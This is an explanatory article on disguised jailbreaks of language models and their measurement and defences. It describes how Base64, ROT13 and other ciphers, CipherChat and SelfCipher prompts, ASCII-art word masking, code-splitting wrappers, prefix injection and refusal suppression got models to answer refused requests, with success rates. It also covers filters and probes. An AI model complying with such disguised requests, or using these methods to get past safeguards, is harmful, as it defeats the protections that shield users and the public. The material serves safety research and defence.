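# Why hand-made jailbreak encodings and disguises stop working, and how little they test

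## What is a disguised jailbreak?

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In a disguised jailbreak, the attacker keeps the request but changes its form, by converting it into an encoding such as Base64, a simple cipher, a picture made of letters or a piece of computer code. The disguise is a fixed transformation that hides the wording from anyone skimming the text, but the model can still recover the meaning. Users have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media since its first release, and by 2023 researchers were studying them systematically.

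### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In doing so, it learns grammar, facts, programming languages and many text formats that nobody set out to teach it. Developers then train it on instructions so that it answers questions. The pretraining text inevitably contains harmful material, and *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers therefore put their models through safety training before release. Safety training teaches the model which requests to refuse, typically by rewarding the responses that human raters, or another AI model, prefer. It changes how the model responds to certain kinds of request but leaves most of its underlying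 knowledge in place.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack in a way that much later work follows. The attacker starts with a request P that safety training has taught the model to refuse, submits a modified version P′, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every question about the weather. If the model refuses to answer "Will it rain tomorrow?" but gives a forecast when the same question is written in Base64, the attacker has jailbroken it. Real models did this in 2023. Anthropic's Claude v1.3, for example, answered a Base64 version of a request that it refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues attribute this to mismatched generalization, which means that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover.

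### Two disguises worked through

Engineers devised Base64 to carry arbitrary data, such as an email attachment, through channels that handle only text. A computer stores text as bytes, each a number from 0 to 255 written in eight binary digits, or bits. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard, which takes three bytes at a time and splits their 24 bits into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 and corresponds to one character in a fixed table: capital letters for 0 to 25, small letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, "+" for 62 and "/" for 63.

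Take the phrase "Good day". Its first three letters go through the following steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | G, o, o |
| Byte values | 71, 111, 111 |
| Eight bits each | 01000111 01101111 01101111 |
| The same bits in sixes | 010001 110110 111101 101111 |
| Values of the groups | 17, 54, 61, 47 |
| Characters from the table | R, 2, 9, v |

The next three characters ("d", a space, "d") become "ZCBk" in the same way. That leaves "ay", which is only 16 bits, so the encoder adds two zeros to fill a third group of six and writes an equals sign to complete the block of four. The original eight characters become twelve: R29vZCBkYXk=. The "2" near the start combines the last two bits of "G" with the first four of "o", so the output doesn't match the input letter for letter, and a program searching it for the word "day" won't find it.

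ROT13 is much simpler. It moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, and leaves spaces and punctuation unchanged. "Good day" becomes "Tbbq qnl", where the double letter is still visible. Because the alphabet has twenty-six letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original text. People posting to Usenet discussion groups in the early 1980s used it to hide punchlines and spoilers.

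Proper encryption depends on a key that outsiders lack. Neither scheme has a key, so anyone who recognises the scheme can reverse it at once, and so can a program. Josefsson warns that such an encoding hides a password from the eye but "does not provide any computational confidentiality", and mentions users who revealed a password by including a record of network traffic in a report about some other problem. An attacker needs the disguise to be reversible, because a model that could not undo it could not answer the question inside. But a filter can then also decode the string before checking it.

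### Who makes the attack, and whether it changes

A person writes some attacks by hand, thinking up the wording or picking the encoding, and a program generates others. In the survey by Yi and colleagues, templates and rewritten prompts are mostly hand-written. The automated methods include gradient-based ones, which use the model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that makes compliance more likely, and ones that use a second language model to write the prompts.

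Attacks can also be static or adaptive. An attacker sends a static attack unchanged, whatever the model replies, but revises an adaptive attack in response to the replies or to the defence in use. This distinction is separate from the previous one, and all four combinations exist.

| | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Someone copies a published Base64 wrapper and sends it as it stands | A person reads each refusal and rewords the next attempt |
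| Machine-generated | A program computes a string on one model, and the attacker reuses it on others | A program scores each reply and alters the next prompt accordingly |

A hand-written attack need not be static, although the best-known disguises are both. If a new model withstands a list of these disguises, the test has covered only attacks that nobody revised after they failed. It does not show that people can no longer break the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system with consent to find its weaknesses. The more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario, while the static attacks succeeded in none. Machine-made attacks also lose their effectiveness once somebody saves them in a test set and replays them.

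### What a request passes through

Most users reach a model through a product that surrounds it with several layers, and a disguise has to get past all of them.

Account rules determine who may use which abilities. OpenAI's safety documentation for the GPT-5.6 models describes programs that reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology capabilities for trusted defenders, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations. The system prompt comes next. It is a set of instructions that the company running the product places before the user's message, and it might restrict the model to discussing cooking. An input classifier then checks the request before the model answers it. This is one use of a safeguard classifier, a separate model that blocks what it classifies as harmful. Anthropic describes its own as AI systems that accompany the main model. The main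 model may then refuse the request because of its safety training. Finally, an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it.

The two classifiers can be the same piece of software. *LionGuard 2* (2025) presents a moderation system, available on the Singapore Government's AI Guardian platform, that screens both prompts and responses. OpenAI similarly checks the text and images that go into ChatGPT's image generator, and then the finished picture. A detection does not always lead to a refusal. According to an Anthropic announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a request in certain sensitive fields, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice.

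How well a disguise works depends a good deal on whether the model's reply is disguised too. A Base64 question about the weather may get past an input classifier that handles only ordinary English. But if the model replies with a forecast in plain English, the output classifier can read it without decoding anything.

Researchers often skip most of these layers by running a downloaded model on their own machines or by sending text to a model from other software through its programming interface (API). But developers can attach a classifier such as LionGuard 2 even to an ordinary API request, so a test result means little unless we know which safeguards were on. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model, released with different levels of safeguards. A jailbreak that works on one may not work on the other.

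*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much filters around a model affect the success of jailbreaks. It counted an attack as successful against the full system only if the prompt passed a filter, the model's answer passed the same filter, and that answer was harmful. One of the attacks, CodeChameleon, scrambles a request and places it in a programming task that includes instructions for unscrambling it. It succeeded 38% of the time against an unfiltered Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 5% of the disguised inputs, and 76% of the attempts went undetected at both stages. PromptGuard, a Meta filter trained on adversarial inputs, flagged every disguised input.

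Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique they tried, and concluded that earlier studies may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice. That seems right, but a filter that flags everything would also detect every jailbreak, while causing over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests as a side effect of a defence. They therefore paired their 417 harmful requests with 417 harmless ones on the same topics. Product tests can also understate how vulnerable a model is. When a product blocks a disguised request, the tester may not know which layer blocked it, and the underlying model may be as vulnerable as before.

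### Counting successes

Studies report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful jailbreaks. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases to search for, or another language model. A lenient judge can greatly inflate this rate.

If a tester sends 100 weather questions in Base64 to the imaginary model that refuses to discuss the weather, it might refuse 40, decode another 50 but only print them in English, and answer the remaining 10 with a forecast. A judge that only searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would find them in 40 replies and report a success rate of 60%. A judge that looks for a forecast would report 10% for the same replies.

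Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the relation as a formula. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Then, on average,

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In the weather example, α is 0.10. The lenient judge labels every real success correctly (TPR = 1) but also counts 50 of the 90 failures as successes (FPR ≈ 0.56), so the formula gives 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. When real successes are rare, the second term can be much larger than the first because nearly all the replies are failures. The less often an old disguise works, the more its reported rate depends on the judge's mistakes.

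Real results can be at least as extreme as the invented numbers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages that are scarce in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword search counted 96.0% of these attempts as successes, while a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, put the translation attack's success rate at 62.7%. It put an attack based on nested fiction at zero, although the language-model judge put that attack at 37.3%. Without human labels for each reply, we can't tell which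 of these two judges was more accurate.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Many studies allow several tries and count a request as a success if any of them works. If each independent try has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 90 works is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, with no change to the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, which must have raised that figure. Still, an 80% success rate on the best of 50 tries may not be due to the disguise at all.

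Newer evaluations guard against some of this. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) design sends every request both plain and transformed under the same conditions to isolate the effect of the transformation. It also checks the automated judges against human labels. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only when at least four of five judges from different model families rate the reply as harmful, because a single automated judge tends to count any reply that opens agreeably as a jailbreak. An earlier version of that study used three judges, one of which confirmed 99 to 100% of the replies that reached it.

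Even a carefully measured success rate depends on how the researchers defined success. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases. They did not score the on-topic responses for quality or accuracy, so a wrong answer could count as a full success. Their success rates therefore measure how often a disguise got past the model's refusal.

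## Why would a model answer in code what it refuses in plain English?

A model has to decode a Base64 question to answer it, so the disguise can't work simply by making the request unreadable. Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations in 2023. The first is competing objectives, in which the training that makes a model fluent and obliging conflicts with the training that makes it refuse. The second is mismatched generalization, described earlier. Encodings mainly exploit the second, although Base64 seems to exploit both.

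### Competing objectives

Predicting text, following instructions and refusing certain requests are usually compatible aims, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict.

Take the imaginary model that refuses questions about the weather, and suppose an attacker tells it to begin its reply with "Certainly, here is the forecast". That instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it complies. Since the model writes token by token, the probability of its whole reply is a product:

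P(reply) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The probability of each later token depends on the obliging opening. In ordinary text, an apology rarely follows such an opening, so a forecast is more likely to come next. Wei and colleagues call this technique prefix injection. They also tried refusal suppression, which forbids phrases that refusals usually contain.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested whether the wording of two attacks, prefix injection and refusal suppression, mattered by altering each one. GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests under prefix injection, but only 6% when the required opening was "Hello!", which could just as easily come before a refusal. Refusal suppression succeeded on 25% of requests, and reversing its rules brought that to zero.

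Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to what developers optimise. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited. In simplified form, its training maximises

reward − β × (divergence from the model before this stage) + γ × (success at predicting pretraining text).

The reward reflects human preferences, including the preference for refusing harmful requests. The other two terms keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, and β and γ set their weight. Safety is therefore one consideration among several, and a prompt can make refusal score badly on the others. If that is right, a larger model trained on the same objective will have the same weakness.

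### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is far more varied. Large models learn from it to read Base64 and follow instructions written in it. The examples in safety training probably don't include such instructions. A developer can teach a model to refuse "Will it rain tomorrow?" without showing it V2lsbCBpdCByYWluIHRvbW9ycm93Pw==, which is the same question in Base64. Whether the model also refuses the encoded version depends on how far it generalises from the examples it was trained on.

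Safety training does generalise to some extent. Developers had reported that safety training in one language carried over to others, but Wei and colleagues took the success of Base64 as a warning against trusting such reports too far. The same explanation covers some prompts that hide nothing, such as a request for the answer in an unusual data format.

Encodings belong mainly here because they change the form of a request without adding any instruction that conflicts with refusing. But the Base64 attack in the 2023 experiment also told the model to answer in Base64, which made a large difference. With both question and answer encoded, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. Those figures fell to 9% and 0% when the researchers encoded only the question, and to 6% and 3% when they encoded only the answer.

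Wei and colleagues infer that how a model begins its reply affects whether it refuses, as in prefix injection. A model that has learned to open refusals with a stock English apology may not have learned to do so in Base64. The researchers also conclude that encoding the question matters more than encoding the answer, but the evidence is weak. The success rates of 9% and 6% represent three and two successes out of 32 requests, and the order was reversed on Claude.

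### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues collected their results in late April and early May 2023. They tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their 32 curated requests came from the developers' red teaming, with 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from an Anthropic dataset. These requests were a hard test because similar examples had informed the models' safety training. The researchers then tried the three best methods on 317 more requests, which GPT-4 had generated and which both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. They didn't look at this second set until they had collected the data. They labelled every reply by hand because many came back encoded or garbled.

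When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the curated requests and Claude answered none. Most single methods worked on a minority of requests, but combining several, including Base64, worked much better. The combination that worked best on GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of the curated requests with that model and 81% with Claude, where a slightly simpler combination did marginally better. On the held-out requests, the same combination succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so it wasn't merely tuned to the original 32.

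The paper also reports that an "adaptive attack" succeeded on 100% of the curated requests. This figure counts a request as a success if any of 28 methods worked on it. Nobody revised a prompt after reading a reply, so the figure describes 28 static attacks, each tried once per request. It does show that blocking any one method would have left most requests open to another.

### The capability window

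The Base64 results differ greatly between models. The unclear outcomes explain why, because an unclear reply often meant the model had not understood the input.

| Disguise | Model | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| Base64 | GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Base64 | Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| ROT13 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 19% | 75% |
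| ROT13 | GPT-4 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| ROT13 | Claude v1.3 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly resisted Base64 because it couldn't read it. It also failed a harmless control question, a riddle whose answer was "unicorn", in every Base64 version, while GPT-4 solved the riddle. The combination that succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 succeeded on only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. By contrast, one popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4.

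A disguise therefore has a capability window. It needs a model able to decode it and safety training that doesn't reach it. As a rough calculation,

success rate = P(model decodes the request) × P(model answers, given that it decoded it).

If we treat every unclear reply as a failure to decode, GPT-4 decoded 38% of the ROT13 requests and answered 42% of those, or 16% overall. It decoded all of the Base64 requests and answered 34%. ROT13 was the weaker disguise because GPT-4 decoded it less often, rather than because it refused more of what it decoded. The split is only approximate, because a model can refuse a string it hasn't understood, or decode a request and then give an off-topic reply.

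An encoded jailbreak fails if the model can't read the encoding or if its safety training extends to the encoded form. GPT-4 could read Base64 and refused two thirds of the Base64 requests, so its safety training had extended to Base64, but unreliably.

Wei and colleagues expected new encodings to get past refusals as models improved, and suggested that GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13 where GPT-4 could not. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) suggests that ciphers and rare languages, which tend to make answers worse, may become more dangerous as models get better at reading them. Small models can still be unable to read an encoding years later. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, none could read Base64.

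Zhang and colleagues therefore relied mainly on homoglyphs, letters replaced by near-identical characters from other alphabets, which all four models could read. They sent the models harmful requests and harmless ones on matching themes, then calculated the refusal rate for the harmful set minus the rate for the harmless set, which they call the harm gap. For Llama 3.1 in plain text, the gap was 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82. In homoglyphs, the model refused 99% of both sets, so the gap was zero and its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

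Much of that effect came from the wrapper, which is the added notice that an encoding is in use and the instructions to work with it. Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests when the wrapper surrounded unaltered text. The wrapper alone hardly affected Qwen 2.5. When requests were written in homoglyphs, Qwen 2.5 refused 91% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones.

The same researchers tested generalization more directly by following one model, Tülu 3, through successive stages of its training. Between the first and last stages, its harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 in homoglyphs. Training improved the model's handling of plain and disguised requests by about the same amount, so the shortfall for disguised requests stayed at roughly 0.35. These results suggest that mismatched generalization can be partial, with safety training covering a disguise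 less well than plain text but still covering it to some degree.

### Training against one form of attack

In an early case of training against a particular kind of jailbreak, Anthropic appears to have taught Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Wei and colleagues tried four popular role-play prompts, the best of which worked on 75% of the curated requests with GPT-4. They write that all four failed on Claude, though their detailed results show a 9% success rate for one. Under two of the prompts, Claude also failed the harmless unicorn riddle, which suggests that it had learned to reject the role-play form as well as the harmful content.

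That training did little against other forms of jailbreak. Every one of the 32 curated requests succeeded on Claude under at least one method, and Base64 alone succeeded more often on Claude than on GPT-4. Role play and Base64 look almost nothing alike, so there was no particular reason for training against one to carry over to the other.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes something similar in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers put spaces between the letters of a dangerous word, the model refused more readily than with the normal spelling. It refused even a harmless safety question about detecting the object the word named. The researchers speculate that the spacing resembled jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no direct evidence for this.

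### Should safeguards be as capable as the model?

Wei and colleagues propose safety-capability parity as a remedy, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument follows from the capability window. If a strong model can read Base64 but the weaker model filtering its inputs can't, an attacker can use Base64 to get messages past the filter. Human reviewers have the same difficulty reading these messages. Developers also can't easily list all the abilities they need to cover. When Wei and colleagues asked the models to devise their own disguises, Claude came up with Base64 and GPT-4 with a Spanish version of leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits and symbols.

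Parity seems more than is necessary for a familiar encoding such as Base64, which ordinary software can decode. A filter can also block strange-looking input without understanding it, though it will then refuse some harmless requests. The case for parity is much stronger for a disguise that nobody has listed yet, because the defender has no decoder ready and the model may not need one.

Making safety mechanisms as capable as the model also doesn't resolve its competing objectives, because a better filter doesn't change what the model was optimised for. Wei and colleagues suggest that removing that conflict might require building human values into pretraining.

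The researchers admit that their evidence for both causes is indirect. They could send prompts to GPT-4 and Claude and read the replies, but could not inspect the training data or the models' internal workings. Their altered prompts show that particular wording and encodings matter, but they can't establish why. They call for studies of models that researchers can inspect.

### Evidence from inside models

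Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained a small model on an artificial language whose inputs combine a task with some material to perform it on. They then taught it to return a blank for combinations they designated unsafe. They imitated mismatched generalization by giving some tasks a second name that never appeared in safety training, and competing objectives by combining a safe task with an unsafe one.

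They then compared the model's weights before and after safety training. If W is a weight matrix before it, ΔW the change it makes and a the signal arriving from an input, the layer computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

ΔWa was close to zero for safe inputs, so the model processed them much as before, but it was large for unsafe inputs and led to the blank. Successful jailbreaks of both kinds produced signals resembling those of safe inputs, so ΔW barely affected them even though the added safety mechanism was intact.

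This is the most direct support for the 2023 explanation. Jain and colleagues found that safety training also separates safe from unsafe requests inside Llama models, but they analyzed the imitated jailbreaks in the artificial language and examined only the attacks that had succeeded.

In full-sized models, however, recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies two directions in a model's internal states, one associated with harmfulness and one with refusal. The researchers asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Pushing the internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left it at no. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. A model may therefore represent a request as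 harmful and still answer it.

*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) finds that harmful and harmless prompts become harder to tell apart internally once disguised. This seems to suggest that models recognize harm less well in disguised prompts, but the paper measured the difference at the last token of the prompt. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the states at that position reflect whether the model will refuse, and the harmfulness signal sits slightly earlier, at the end of the user's instruction. The disguises may therefore have weakened the refusal signal more than the recognition of harm.

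With ciphers, recognizing harmful intent seems to depend on whether the model can read the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tests probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal states for signs of harmful intent. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful input above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. On five ciphers the model couldn't read, the probes scored about 57% to 67%. After the researchers taught the model those ciphers, the same probes scored 96% to 99% without being retrained.

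In principle, this is an easy way to reach parity, because a probe inherits the model's own ability to decode, and a model that can't read a cipher can't usefully answer in it either. But a model may not represent a hidden word in time for a probe to catch it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined a prompt that hid a word in the initials of other words, as "Kind Iguanas Trade Eggs" hides "kite". Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the hidden word letter by letter, through separate processes that it never combined into the word's meaning. It had an internal representation of the word only after writing it.

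Even then the model didn't refuse at once. The features associated with harmful requests became strongly active only after it had restated the request in its own reply, and by then grammar and consistency favoured finishing the sentence. It refused at the start of the next sentence. When the researchers artificially activated a feature representing the whole request as soon as the word appeared, the model could refuse immediately. In this case the disguise got the model to start answering and something very like competing objectives kept it going, which fits the finding that Base64 worked best when the answer was encoded too. However, the researchers studied one prompt on one model, and they expect other jailbreaks to work differently.

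*HARC* (2026) finds a similar delay in other attacks. Jailbreaks suppressed the signals for harm and refusal while the model processed the prompt, and recognition of harm returned during the answer, too late to change its course. Both signals came back strongly for two attacks written in ordinary language, but only moderately for CodeAttack, which wraps a request in computer code. Findings about role-play prompts may therefore not apply to disguised requests.

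Nobody has yet fully explained why a model's refusals stop corresponding to how harmful a request is when the text is encoded. Zhang and colleagues tried to explain their homoglyph results with a probe, but withdrew the explanation because they had fitted the probe to the same requests they later scored, and it had learned to identify individual requests instead of the property they were looking for.

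## What kinds of disguise have people made?

Most published disguises are one of four kinds: character encodings and ciphers, pictures made of symbols, computer code wrapped around the request, and changes to individual words. Some hide every character of a request, some hide only the word most likely to cause a refusal, and several hide nothing from a careful human reader.

Researchers group disguises in different ways. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. The team drew the scheme from earlier papers and refined it on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian language model. Its "Encoding & Obfuscation" family includes misspellings, look-alike letters and words broken up by punctuation. Requests cut into fragments are in a different family, together with prompts that overload the model with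 complicated tasks. Sorting disguises by the ability a model needs to undo them is more useful to a defender, because that ability determines which models are exposed.

### Character encodings and ciphers

One kind of disguise replaces every character of a request. Base64 and ROT13 are examples. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) tried several others in a framework called CipherChat, including a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter three places along the alphabet, Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so that A becomes Z, and ASCII, the standard that gives each character a number.

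| Scheme | "Good day" |
|---|---|
| Caesar, three places | `Jrrg gdb` |
| Atbash | `Tllw wzb` |
| Morse code | `--. --- --- -.. / -.. .- -.--` |
| ASCII numbers | `71 111 111 100 32 100 97 121` |

A model can decode such a scheme only if it already knows the rule or can learn it from the prompt, so CipherChat teaches the rule in the prompt. The attacker tells the model that it is an expert in the cipher, explains the rule and adds three sample exchanges, written in cipher, in which the assistant gives harmful answers. The real request follows, also in cipher. The model usually replies in cipher too, and an ordinary program decodes the reply. A filter that reads only plain text therefore misses both the request and the reply.

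Yuan and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with 199 requests in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 also judged the replies, and a human check in one category found its judgments correct 96.3% of the time. ASCII, the most effective English cipher, produced unsafe answers 23.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% of the time on GPT-4.

Much of that gap comes from reading ability. Human annotators looked at 50 replies for each cipher and counted those that were natural and relevant to the request. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 48% of the ASCII replies met that standard, and none did in Caesar, Morse or Atbash. For GPT-4, the figures were 100% in ASCII, 94% in Caesar, 86% in Morse and 24% in Atbash. A model can read a cipher and still answer safely. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave relevant replies to 96% of the ASCII requests, and none of its replies was unsafe.

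Yuan and colleagues also devised SelfCipher, which contains no real cipher. The attacker says the conversation will take place in an unspecified "Cipher Code" but writes the samples and the request in ordinary language. The researchers report that SelfCipher outperformed the real ciphers in almost all cases. In the crimes category, for which they list every cipher, it led in only two of the four combinations of model and language. On GPT-4 in English, it produced unsafe answers 70.9% of the time, slightly less often than Caesar at 73.4%.

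SelfCipher leaves the wording in full view, so mismatched generalization to an unfamiliar text format can't fully explain why it works. It needed both the pretence of a cipher and harmful sample answers to have much effect. With both, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 70.9% of the time. That rate fell to 1.0% when the researchers replaced "Cipher Code" with "English", and also when they kept the cipher story but made the sample answers harmless. Harmful samples in plain English, without any mention of ciphers, also produced only 1.0%.

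The same test gives a better idea of what the real ciphers contributed. With harmless samples, ASCII's rate of unsafe answers in the crimes category fell from 68.3% to 2.0%, so the cipher that did best in the main results depended almost entirely on the harmful samples. Morse and Caesar still produced unsafe answers 39.7% and 25.6% of the time, so hiding the wording does seem to have made a substantial difference with these two.

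Ciphers leave a trace in the way a model's software divides text into tokens. Most chat models use a tokenizer that builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of characters that occur together most often. Common words end up as single tokens, but an enciphered word is rare and splits into several short ones. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, give the example of an English passage of 613 characters, which GPT-4o's tokenizer divides into 128 tokens. After a Caesar shift, the passage has the same length but takes 294 tokens. The average falls from

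613 ÷ 128 ≈ 4.8 characters per token to 613 ÷ 294 ≈ 2.1.

Zychlinski and Kainan set the cut-off for that tokenizer at 2.92. They took about 20,000 English prompts and made five disguised copies of each, using Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak. With a cut-off for each of four tokenizers, the method distinguished disguised prompts from ordinary ones with at least 99.1% accuracy. They chose the cut-offs on the same prompts they scored, which probably inflates the accuracy a little. Chinese and Arabic text also uses short tokens, so they added a second tokenizer to avoid flagging it. To catch an encoded passage inside normal text, they suggest checking a few tokens at a time.

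This check takes almost no extra computation because the software has to tokenize the prompt anyway. But it detects encoding rather than harm, so it will also flag a harmless Base64 string that someone pastes in to ask what it means.

### ASCII art

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ArtPrompt*, hide much less of the request. Their attack, also called ArtPrompt, removes only the words likely to trigger a refusal and draws them with keyboard characters. The rest of the request stays in plain English. The word "HI" might look like this:

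```
#   #  ###
#   #   #
#####   #
#   #   #
#   #  ###
```

A person sees two letters at once, while a language model receives the rows one after another as a single sequence of tokens, with the left stroke of the H scattered among other symbols. To read the letter, the model has to work out which characters line up vertically.

Jiang and colleagues built a test of this ability from harmless letters and digits. One part has 8,424 single characters in 234 fonts, and the other has 8,000 sequences of two to four characters in ten fonts. The best model, GPT-4, identified 25.19% of the single characters and 3.26% of the sequences. They also gave partial credit, so reading "a7c" as "a1c" earned two thirds of a point. GPT-3.5 averaged up to 54% on that measure, although it almost never got a whole sequence right. Worked examples in the prompt helped only slightly.

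Attackers could use drawings of words that models couldn't read properly because the surrounding words stayed in plain English. If someone asks "Will it ___ tomorrow?" and draws the missing word, a model can guess "rain" from the context. Jiang and colleagues relied on this kind of guess. Later researchers found that the attack doesn't need the picture.

The ArtPrompt paper tested its attack on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. One setting used only the font that worked best, and the other allowed any font.

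| Model | Single characters read | Not refused, any font | Success, best font | Success, any font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.5% | 92% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 25.2% | 98% | 16% | 32% |
| Claude 2 | 11.2% | 60% | 20% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.0% | 100% | 60% | 76% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.0% | 68% | 14% | 20% |

The averages were 36% with the best font and 52% with any font, compared with 1% for the same requests in plain English. The 52% must count a request as a success if any of the fonts worked on it, since no single font can do better than the best one. GPT-4's results also depend heavily on how success is defined. It refused only 2% of the requests in the any-font setting, but only 32% of its replies received the top harm rating.

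The attack did not always work better on models that read the art better. GPT-4 read it best but gave fewer harmful answers than three of the other models. Making the art harder to read by stacking the letters vertically did weaken the attack, lowering the average success rate in the any-font setting from 52% to 31%.

Jiang and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 to read the art, which raised its accuracy from about 10% to 72%. The share of its replies with the top harm rating then fell from 72% to 64%. They take this as a sign that teaching models to read such text could reduce the weakness, but the drop amounts to four replies out of 50.

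People can spot ASCII art at a glance, but a standard automatic defense, the perplexity filter, did little to stop it. The filter blocks text that is too hard for a language model to predict. In the any-font setting, it lowered ArtPrompt's average success rate only from 52% to 50%, perhaps because long runs of the same symbol are easy to predict. Paraphrasing the prompt before the model answered it worked better, presumably because rewriting breaks up the drawing. This cut the average to 39% and the rate on Claude from 52% to 8%, but the rate rose slightly on GPT-4 and Llama 2.

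### Code and structured-language wrappers

The third family depends on a model's ability to follow a program. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* that models trained to follow instructions can store text under a name, join two pieces of text, carry out steps in order and choose between branches, as ordinary programs do. If a user sets a = "Will it rain" and b = " tomorrow?" and asks for an answer to a + b, the model puts the question together and answers it. Neither piece is a complete question, so a filter that examines each one separately may find nothing to block.

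Kang and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's models with 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. A prompt succeeded if OpenAI's input and output filters flagged nothing and the model gave a usable reply. In 13 scenarios, including all the scams and product promotions, the request succeeded without any disguise. Splitting the request succeeded in 11 of the remaining 12, which is the 92% the researchers report. They needed fewer than ten attempts to write each prompt, so they had already adjusted the attacks before the final count. OpenAI later blocked many of the exact prompts.

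The researchers also argue that input filters have a basic limit. No general method can predict what every possible program will do without running it, and a prompt that works like a program may be just as hard to predict. This rules out a perfect input filter, but a filter can detect two strings that form a question without being able to predict every program. An output classifier can also check the finished answer.

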